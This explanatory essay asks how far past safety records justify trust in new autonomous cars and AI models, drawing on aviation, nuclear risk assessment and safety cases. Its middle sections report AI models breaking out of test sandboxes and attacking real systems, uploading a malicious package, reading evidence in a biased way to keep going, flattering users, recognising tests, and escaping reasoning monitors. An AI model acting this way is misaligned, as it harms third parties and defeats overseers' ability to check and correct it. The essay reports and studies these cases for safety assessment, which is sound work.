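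Most people would reject that conclusion, probably rightly, because a car that is nearly perfect in one city is unlikely to be terrible in the next. But that is an additional belief, which the assessor never stated. Salako and colleagues see this as an advantage of the method, because assessors who get an absurd worst case learn that they have left out a belief and then have to find evidence for it. The builders of Ariane 5 could have argued the same way about a platform that had been very reliable on one rocket, but it failed at once on the next.

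The exact turning point matters little in practice, because few products have such long records. The top row shows a more useful result, which is that an assessor who brings in a very short record from City A needs slightly more driving in City B than one who ignores City A. So a claim that two situations are similar doesn't always help, even when it is probably true.

### Mileage across software versions

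In real fleets, software and operating conditions change at the same time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025. That year, the company estimated that its rate of injury-causing crashes was about 80% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that the service was safer than human driving over that period. But the total covers successive software versions, so it doesn't show how safe any one of them was or how safe the next will be.

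How much the old record matters after a change depends on how common the harm is. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a fleet has 0.8. A new version that lost the whole advantage would have about four in its first million miles. If the rate were still 0.8, the chance of four or more would be less than 1%. A large fleet can drive a million miles in a week or so, so the operator would soon notice. For injury crashes, each version can quickly build up its own record, so the old one hardly matters.

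Fatal crashes are too rare to judge each version on its own record alone. Salako and colleagues cite a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for human drivers in America. By the 3/n rule, showing that one version is at least that safe would take about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. If the operator replaces the version after 20 million miles without one, that record supports only an upper bound of 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Any stronger claim has to rely on the records of earlier versions, which requires confidence that the updates did not make the system less safe.

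A low rate of injury crashes is some evidence that fatal ones are rare too, since many of the same mistakes cause both. It would be weaker evidence against a rare fault with severe effects, like the one in Ariane 5's software. An update could reduce minor collisions and still introduce such a fault.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. Salako and Muhammad say that their results hold only between significant software updates, which include further training and moving the threshold at which the car decides to act. They describe a log that records the software version and the conditions for each decision by a safety monitor, for example version 5.2, in a city, by day, on a dry road, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

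Some of those entries are hard to fill in. If the monitor lets the car continue and nothing happens, the decision was probably right, but if it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. A record of safe outcomes can therefore hide many false alarms, and a new version that brakes less often could look safer or more dangerous depending on how the analysts labelled the old decisions.

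Careful labels also make the record look much shorter. If 100 million miles are split among ten software versions and 20 sets of conditions, the average is 500,000 miles per combination. Rare combinations will have far fewer, and some will have none. To quote the full 100 million, an operator has to argue that the differences between versions and conditions don't matter for the claim, and detailed logs at least let others check that argument.

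## What use in the field shows about machine-learning safety techniques

Companies that make chatbots face the same problem as Waymo, because they also change their product while its record is still growing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

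A good record in AI could belong to one model, to a safety technique that developers apply to successive models, or to a developer's whole process for deciding whether its models are safe. A single model is the easiest to start with because it gets so much use.

### A billion conversations

If a chatbot has a billion ordinary conversations without destroying data that a user wanted to keep, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that it destroys such data in fewer than three conversations per billion. A popular chatbot could have a billion conversations within weeks. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in Littlewood and Strigini's example would need about 300 years to fly a billion hours.

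But the bound applies only to the mixture of conversations in the record. Suppose one conversation in 10 million gives the model control of a company's main database, where it could do the most damage. The record contains only 100 such tasks, and 100 successes support a bound of 3% on their failure rate. A company that gave the model 1,000 of these tasks a month could lose data 30 times a month without contradicting the record. Lowering the bound to one failure in 1,000 would take 3,000 successful database tasks, and at this rate it would take about 30 billion conversations to include that many. Testing the model on database tasks directly would be much quicker, provided the test tasks are enough like real ones.

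The calculation also assumes that users notice and report every failure. If they report only one in 100, a billion conversations without a report support a bound of about three failures in 10 million, which is 100 times weaker.

Some failures take time to notice. A model might write a program with a security hole that no criminal finds for a year. Suppose harms like this take a year on average to come to light, with the same chance each day, and the developer replaces the model after three months of steady use. The share that has come to light by then is

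1 − (1 − e^(−0.25)) / 0.25 ≈ 12%

More users won't raise this percentage. People also need time to find new uses for a model and new ways to abuse it, just as the Therac-25's operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger its fault.

When the developer replaces the model, the new model can quickly build up its own record on everyday conversations, because they are common, like Waymo's injury crashes. The database tasks are more like fatal crashes, because 100 successes are too few to begin with and the new model starts again from zero. The old record can still help if there is good reason to think the new model is no worse and some tests support this.

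### Eight generations of one technique

Techniques last longer than models: developers have used preference training on chatbots since 2022 and still use versions of it. If we treat each model generation as one trial of the technique, and eight generations in a row have been as safe as the developer said they would be, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be too. The chance that the next eight all will be is 9/17, or 53%.

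The amount of use does not affect this calculation. Each of the eight models may have had a billion conversations, but all the conversations with one model test the result of the same training. If a new generation comes out every four months, eight generations take less than three years, while the 98 successes needed for 99% would take almost 33 years.

Heavy use does make it more likely that the eight successes are real, and not false passes that nobody has discovered.

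Developers could get more trials by counting small updates, but these are easier tests than new models because each update starts from a model that the technique has already shaped. Counting other companies' models would also add trials, but they wouldn't be independent, because AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff.

### The case for learning from deployment

Developers can reasonably answer this arithmetic by saying that they learn much more from each release than whether it succeeded. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases models in steps, watches how people use them and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the company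 argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

Real use exposes faults that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Users quickly noticed the flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

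In that update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them. Any future model that learns from people's approval could develop the same fault, so developers know to test for it. A technique's known weaknesses remain as long as it stays in use, and a developer with years of experience should know more of them than a newcomer.

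Companies can also release a model gradually, so that its use grows along with its safety record, as an airliner's does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave them only to selected partners, who used them to improve their cyber defences. It made such models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards. Amodei also says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A company can learn from such attempts only if it releases models.

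This is a strong case for releasing models carefully and watching what happens. This approach works best for faults that are common, visible and reversible. Flattery was all three, because millions of people saw it within days and OpenAI could restore the old version.

### What the cybersecurity tests revealed

In July 2026, AI companies disclosed much more serious failures. OpenAI reported on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case.

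All four happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

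The configuration mistake isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's later assessment of its four incidents describes two kinds of bad behaviour: interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could be this severe.

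Ordinary use had given no such warning either. Customers rarely tell a model to carry out a cyberattack and then leave it to work for 10 to 34 hours, as these exercises did. Customers also have safeguards in place that the testers had switched off. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it has studied in depth. Like the interlocks on the Therac-20, such safeguards can hide faults in the system underneath, so a clean record with them on is weak evidence about the model without them.

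The size of the problem depends heavily on which uses we count. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work, mostly from tests and training. These figures all come from its assessment:

| What we count | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million records in the wide search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,000 cybersecurity test records in the first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
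| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of the situation | Not a count | About 30% |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the situation | Not a count | About 80% |

The harmful runs outnumber the incidents because one incident consisted of four runs against the same target. Most of the records in the top row come from situations in which the model had little chance to do this kind of harm, so that row is less reassuring than it looks. Someone planning to use Mythos 5 for security work on the open internet would need a figure from much further down the table.

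The incidents also show how long a failure can go unnoticed, even when there is a complete record of it. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic's first search missed it. The company found it only after coming across more test records in August while collecting material for METR. Until then, that model had no known incidents.

Unlike crash investigators, AI developers can restart the system that failed from a point in the record, change one piece of evidence and see what it does next. When Anthropic's researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, used for internal research at Anthropic, had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But it continued in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic could count how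 often the same model continued, whereas the NRC has to calculate how close a reactor came to an accident from a model of the plant.

### What changes from one generation to the next

The lower rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, suggests that developers are learning. But 30% is still high, and learning from one model doesn't guarantee that the next will do well.

Preference training has kept its name, but the outputs people compare have changed. With an early chatbot, a person could read two short answers and choose the better one. A recent model may work for a day on a large program, and the person comparing two results may be unable to check either. Past success with short answers is therefore weak evidence that preference training will work when people have to judge long projects.

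Models are also changing faster. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one year, measured against its earlier pace. Year-old models are therefore a poorer guide to current ones than they used to be.

Safety doesn't always improve steadily, either. Anthropic found that biased reading of evidence had generally become less common across its public models, starting with the Claude 4 series. But Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of the behaviours behind the incidents. An assessor who had extended the trend from earlier models would have expected better. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in training and didn't find one, but it found that adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem, which may explain part of the later improvement.

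Many supposed successes also come from tests, and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of tests might have weakened the company's assessment. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, but recognises 900 of them and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. Even 3% may be too low if the 100 tests it failed to recognise were the easy ones.

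This is partly a reason to rely on real use, where there is no test to recognise. But a model that can tell a test from real work may also be able to tell a trivial request from a chance to do serious damage. If it can, its behaviour on a billion trivial requests would show little about how it would handle the rare important ones.

In the 2026 incidents, models on the real internet mistakenly wrote that they were in a simulation and attacked real systems. This complicates the usual worry about models recognising tests, which is that it might make them look safer than they are. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would have done otherwise.

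### Safe because it was weak

A model can also have a clean record because it wasn't capable of doing much harm. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a technique works. If it doesn't, each model has some chance of causing serious harm that people would notice. The table shows how confident we should be after eight generations without such harm, assuming a working technique prevents it completely.

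| Chance of visible harm per generation if the technique doesn't work | Confidence after eight harmless generations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 52% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

Eight successes provide almost no evidence if the models were too weak to do much harm anyway. Recent generations also provide stronger evidence than early ones. If the chance of harm was 1% for the first six models and 20% for the last two, our confidence should be about 62%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the last two.

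In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims it didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training meant to make the models behave well.

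This matters for the next model because limited capabilities are the one protection that developers are working to remove. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a one in 1,000 chance of being able to carry out the attempt. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 20,000. If the next model's chance of being able to carry it out is one in ten, the overall chance rises to one in 200, even though the training and the safeguards are as good as before. Developers could not have predicted this increase from the first model's harmless record.

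Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, there is less reason to assume that people would have noticed failures, so an uneventful period is weaker evidence that the methods work.

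The review itself was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says the company made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A sceptic could say that METR was too generous because it saw only what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could reply that today's models' weakness is a good reason to call them safe, and that its own argument starts from the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

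That reply is reasonable for the models the report covered, as of July 15, 2026, but it needs to be rechecked for each new model. By the time METR published its review on October 20, Anthropic had finished training a newer one. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, dealt with models that speed up AI research and drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

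### How much Anthropic relies on earlier models

Anthropic doesn't rest its case on uneventful deployment. Its August report argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. It supports this with four claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
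- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The assessment of these models' behaviour suggests that it is unlikely.

Earlier models are clearly only part of the argument. The claim about them takes up about one page and the assessment of the current models about six, though length isn't a measure of importance. "Experience" also covers more than deployment, since Anthropic studies its models in tests too.

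The company's earlier reports treat past experience in a similar way. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) drew on experience with similar models but left out most evidence from after release so that the analysis could carry over to other models. It argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would take a long, reliable and undetected effort, but less about harms from a single action. This distinction is sensible because a model is less likely to sustain a long secret project unnoticed than to do one disastrous thing on a rare occasion. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists experience with earlier models first among its reasons for low prior expectations of harm. The table of contents of Anthropic's April report on the model Mythos Preview (2026) includes both usage patterns and earlier models under background expectations.

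Past experience therefore serves mainly as a prior belief, which the assessment of the new model strengthens. This is legitimate, but the prior may be too favourable if the earlier models were harmless only because they were weak. The two kinds of evidence may also overlap. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the new model is misaligned, and that experience with earlier models and tests of the new one would each miss the problem one time in five. If they miss it independently, two clean results reduce the chance of misalignment to about 4%. If the second always misses what the first misses, the chance is still about 17%. Anthropic would be closer to the second case if it judged its earlier models safe using tests much like the current ones.

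Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems in its August report, which lists as limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the incidents. The company was right to give a few failures more weight than months of ordinary use, because ordinary use is a weak test of the dangerous cases.

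### When written reasoning stops being informative

Some techniques can become less useful even if developers keep applying them in the same way. One example is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which developers can have another model, called a monitor, do. This technique has been very useful, and was Anthropic's main way of working out what had happened in the cybersecurity tests. Aircraft investigators have nothing like it for flight computers.

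A model's chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the important reasoning appears in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. It proposes an indicator for each condition, so that people can see which one failed first.

Developers didn't design models with this kind of monitoring in mind. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses the view of Korbak and colleagues (2025) that readable reasoning is a matter of good fortune and not something inevitable. It also collects several ways in which developers could lose it:

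- They might train a model to satisfy the monitor, so that it learns to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better.
- They might accidentally let the reasoning affect the model's grade during training, with much the same result.
- They might build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.
- They might reward only the final answers and still change the reasoning, because the same model produces both.

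The paper adds a cause of its own, which is a reward that doesn't match what the developer wanted.

Some of these are mistakes that a careful developer can avoid, but others may come with progress itself. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers improve pretraining to make models more capable, which may weaken the monitoring even if the monitoring method stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

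A trend like this violates the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula's assumption that every generation has the same chance of success. Suppose that reading the reasoning catches 95% of dangerous actions in the first generation and five percentage points fewer in each later one. It catches an average of 77.5% over the first eight generations but only 55% in the ninth, so the technique may have its longest record of success when it is least useful.

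A model's written reasoning can also be easy to read and still misleading. In July, Anthropic said, based on what its models had written, that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it should have made weaker claims. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These caught two of the three incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because they relied on its statements that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Written reasoning is still worth reading, but a developer has to measure how well this works for each new model and keep other checks in place.

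### A developer's whole practice

If individual models and techniques change too quickly, it might be better to judge the developer's whole practice, including how it trains and tests models, what it monitors, how it responds to failures, and who can stop a release. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to assess one model when it comes out. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a check at release can come too late or never happen. Anthropic's staff already heavily used the unreleased Model 2, the most capable model in the August report.

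A safety practice can also include the ability to find and correct mistakes, which no single model's record would show. In its favour, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records, published its failures, and gave METR access to staff and data for an independent investigation. But its first search was incomplete, and its first explanation was too favourable to its models. It also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that claim. Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled that better.

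The record of a practice grows slowly. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so eight reports, each counted as a trial, would take two to four years. The practice also changes during that time. The August report alone lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the dates that reports cover, what the company redacts, and how it governs and reviews the reports. Some of these changes may be improvements, but each makes earlier reports a little less comparable to later ones.

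## Whether aviation and nuclear methods bring their record with them to AI

AI developers can't wait decades for their own practices to build up a track record, so some of them, and many researchers, want to borrow methods from industries that already have one. The main candidates are safety cases, probabilistic risk assessment, and certification like aviation's. But the older industries used these methods alongside other things that AI may not have, such as stable designs and accident investigators.

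### Safety cases in developers' rules

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would write safety cases for models with dangerous capabilities, and make such a model generally available only if a corporate governance body approved its case. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) defines several *critical capability levels*. For example, a model reaches one of these levels if it could give people with modest resources enough help with a biological weapon to cause severe additional harm. The company then has to argue in a safety case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

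Whether anyone writes a safety case therefore depends on the company's tests. If the tests wrongly place a model below every level, the company treats the model's risk as acceptable without a safety case.

When a model changes, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A version with the same abilities but worse behaviour wouldn't meet that condition, though monitoring after release could still lead the company to revise the safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on these rules, calls them an improvement but criticises their continued reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

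Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Until February 2026, it required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once its models passed a certain threshold in AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each of several thresholds. For example, a developer would argue that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The policy says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are good enough. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

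*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report, found that several leading developers refer to safety cases, but that adoption is limited and inconsistent and people still dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI. It cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether the controls they described matched what happened in practice. Other research found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without one, a company could fail to notice that an incident contradicts its safety case.

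### Risk assessment without failure rates

Wisakanto and colleagues explain that the nuclear calculation doesn't carry over to modern AI, because engineers can't easily divide a model into parts with their own failure rates, and there is little history of failures to learn from. In their adapted version, assessors trace how each of the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can access could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each estimate.

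Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, describe another approach. Other researchers have applied it to cyberattacks. Analysts start with historical data on how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then look at an AI model's scores on hacking tests and estimate how much the model would raise each figure. A simulation combines the estimates into a range for the expected damage per year.

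This resembles an event tree, but the figures come from a weaker source. Unlike nuclear analysts, AI risk analysts have no catastrophes to compare their estimates with, and few well-documented near-misses. They also struggle to find experts who understand both AI and a field such as biology. Some researchers have therefore used language models as simulated experts, so their risk estimates come from systems much like the ones being assessed.

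Most current risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack takes five skills, and an AI model has a 30% chance of having each one. If the skills are independent, the chance that it has all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. But Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to improve together. If a model with one of the skills always has the others, the chance is 30%, more than 120 times higher. This is the same mistake as treating two pumps as independent when one flood can disable both. The correlations would be hard to estimate, because five skills have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and there is little data on any of them.

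Workshop participants also warned that these risk models cover only some of the ways AI could do harm, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still show that a risk is too high, or help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe.

### *Bounding the Black Box* and aviation's record

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl explicitly use aviation's record to argue that measurable safety thresholds are possible even for very complex systems. They write that DO-178 has an "extraordinary safety record", with no commercial crash attributed to a failure in software certified under it. Their source is Rushby's 2011 paper, which predates the 737 MAX crashes, though those crashes don't contradict the narrow claim about DO-178.

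Their own proposal has two stages. First, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability and the range of variations that the system has to cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then runs a statistical test:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer.
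3. Fit a normal curve to these scores and use it to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake.
4. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl replace DO-178's checks on requirements and code with samples of the system's behaviour, because nobody can review a neural network's learned weights as they would review source code. DO-178's good record therefore doesn't show that their test works. They also borrow aviation's practice of fixing an acceptable failure rate in advance, but that rate comes from the process for the aircraft as a whole rather than from DO-178, which doesn't produce a failure probability.

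Most of their argument doesn't depend on the record. If a regulator publishes the limit, people have to decide openly how much risk they will accept. Outsiders can repeat the test without seeing inside the system, and the developer can rerun it after every update, which suits products that change often. There is also some evidence that the test is accurate. Its estimates were off by less than 1% on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for another program to calculate the exact answer.

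The difficulty is the limit in their main example, an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours. They calculate the margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from the true value. At 99% confidence, the margin for n images is

√(ln(100) / 2n)

Reducing this margin to one in a billion requires testing about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if no altered copy ever fools the system. At a billion images a second, that would take 73 years. In an experiment with misspelt text, the method's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. An error of that size is acceptable for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

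Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept, not a real certification. The test looks practical with a less ambitious limit, since a margin of one in 1,000 requires about 2.3 million images.

They also acknowledge other weaknesses. Their tools have not had the decades of demanding use that DO-178 has. A certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and the developer needs a new one after any material update. Language models are particularly hard to certify, because the formal guarantee depends on scores following a normal curve, and random typing errors often produce scores that don't.

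### What the methods had at home

The table lists six things that helped these methods in their original industries, and whether the most capable general-purpose AI has them.

| What helped | Methods that relied on it most | Does AI have it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable design | DO-178, risk assessment | No | Leading developers train new models every few months, and Google DeepMind checks for changes in capability after further training. |
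| Known ways of failing | Risk assessment, safety cases | Partly | Jackson and colleagues report that analysts have a shared catalogue of cyberattack steps but nothing equivalent for loss of control over AI. |
| Component failure rates | Risk assessment | No | Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers can't easily break a modern AI model into smaller working parts. |
| A specification to test against | DO-178 | Only for narrow tasks | A braking system has to recognise pedestrians, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the standards from which engineers usually derive safety requirements. |
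| Accident investigation | All three | Partly | Anthropic studied its models' break-ins closely, but Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies often fail to connect incidents to their safety documents. |
| An independent regulator | All three | Partly | Jackson and colleagues note that California requires frontier developers to publish risk assessments, but Google DeepMind approves its own safety cases. |

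Risk assessment loses the most value when applied to AI, because its calculations need failure rates and a fairly complete list of ways to fail. DO-178 could work for a narrow product with clear requirements, but much less well for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. Safety cases are the easiest to apply to AI, since people can write a structured argument about any system. Because the method is so flexible, the quality of a safety case depends on its evidence and the people who check it.

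Some of the gaps are easier to close than others. A government could set up an accident investigator or strengthen a regulator within a few years. But nobody knows how to give a neural network separate parts with known failure rates, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to keep the same model for a decade.

### The case for borrowing the discipline

Advocates can accept most of the table and still want AI developers to use these methods. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend the documentation and outside checks that DO-178C requires, and argue that these have helped innovation in aviation by making legal liability more predictable. They also cite research in which failure mode and effects analysis and a similar tool found hazards in machine-learning projects, although developers had to add continuous monitoring after release.

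Jackson and colleagues think building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence. Two models can also give very different estimates of the expected damage even though the same safeguard reduces it most in both.

The best evidence for this view comes from an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests show Gemini lacks these abilities.

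*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment, and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

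Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The reviewers had to choose their own definition because the safety case doesn't give one. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as something that significantly harms humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure might not meet that definition.

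Still, the reviewers could criticize the premise only because Google DeepMind had written it down. They would have had much less to check if the company had just announced that its tests looked reassuring. They praise the safety case as unusually explicit and say it gave them an excellent argument to inspect.

### The case that AI has copied only the form

The same review also supports the critics. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the "model" in the safety case included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis for the case, or evidence about how it developed the model. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked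 the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research, but they held it to the standard for a release decision. They say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision. They report that Greenblatt, a critic from AI safety research, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a safety case is supposed to make people collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

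Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. Most AI safety cases instead rely on tests of a finished model. They want developers to think about hazards when choosing training data, for example by considering what a model will learn about weapons. They also want developers to keep a log of hazards and update the safety argument for as long as the model is in use.

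They also find more basic mistakes. In one published outline, no argument connects a piece of evidence to the claim it is meant to support. An influential paper suggests regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered risk cases and rejected them. If AI researchers leave out most of what older industries do, those industries' experience gives them little reason to use safety cases.

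AI developers can partly justify relying on tests of the finished model. An engineer can choose the shape of a wing and calculate how it will behave, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, so such tests may be the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. But this is no reason to skip a hazard log, which takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

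Older industries have also followed safety procedures in form only. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while procedures remained formally correct. An AI company that closely copied such an industry could copy this habit too.

### Worth trying or worth believing

People in this dispute often mix up the claim that a method is worth trying on AI with the claim that its results on AI deserve the confidence they have earned in aviation and nuclear power.

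The factory inspector caught nine bad parts in ten at both factories, but the share of good parts among those he passed fell from 99.9% at the good factory to about 91% at the poor one. A method borrowed for AI could do worse, because without the conditions in the table it may also catch a smaller share of bad systems. Suppose half of the AI systems that reach an assessor are good, and the method approves all of these but rejects only half of the bad ones. Out of 100 systems, it approves 50 good ones and 25 bad ones, so 67% of approved systems are good.

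The method was worth trying, because 67% is better than the 50% we started with. But one system in three would be bad, and anyone who still expected 99.9% would be prepared for only one in 1,000.

The first claim needs only modest support, because a method can be useful if it sometimes catches a problem that people would otherwise miss. The review of the Gemini safety case found several such problems and took about four months of one person's work. The second claim needs evidence of how often the method is wrong about AI, which a record from aircraft or reactors can't provide.

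Trying a method can do harm, though. Suppose a company would otherwise have kept all 100 AI systems under tight restrictions. If it lifts the restrictions for the 75 that pass, and 25 of those are bad, it has released 25 bad systems because of the method. A developer can avoid this by using the method only to find reasons against a release, not to justify relaxing other safeguards.

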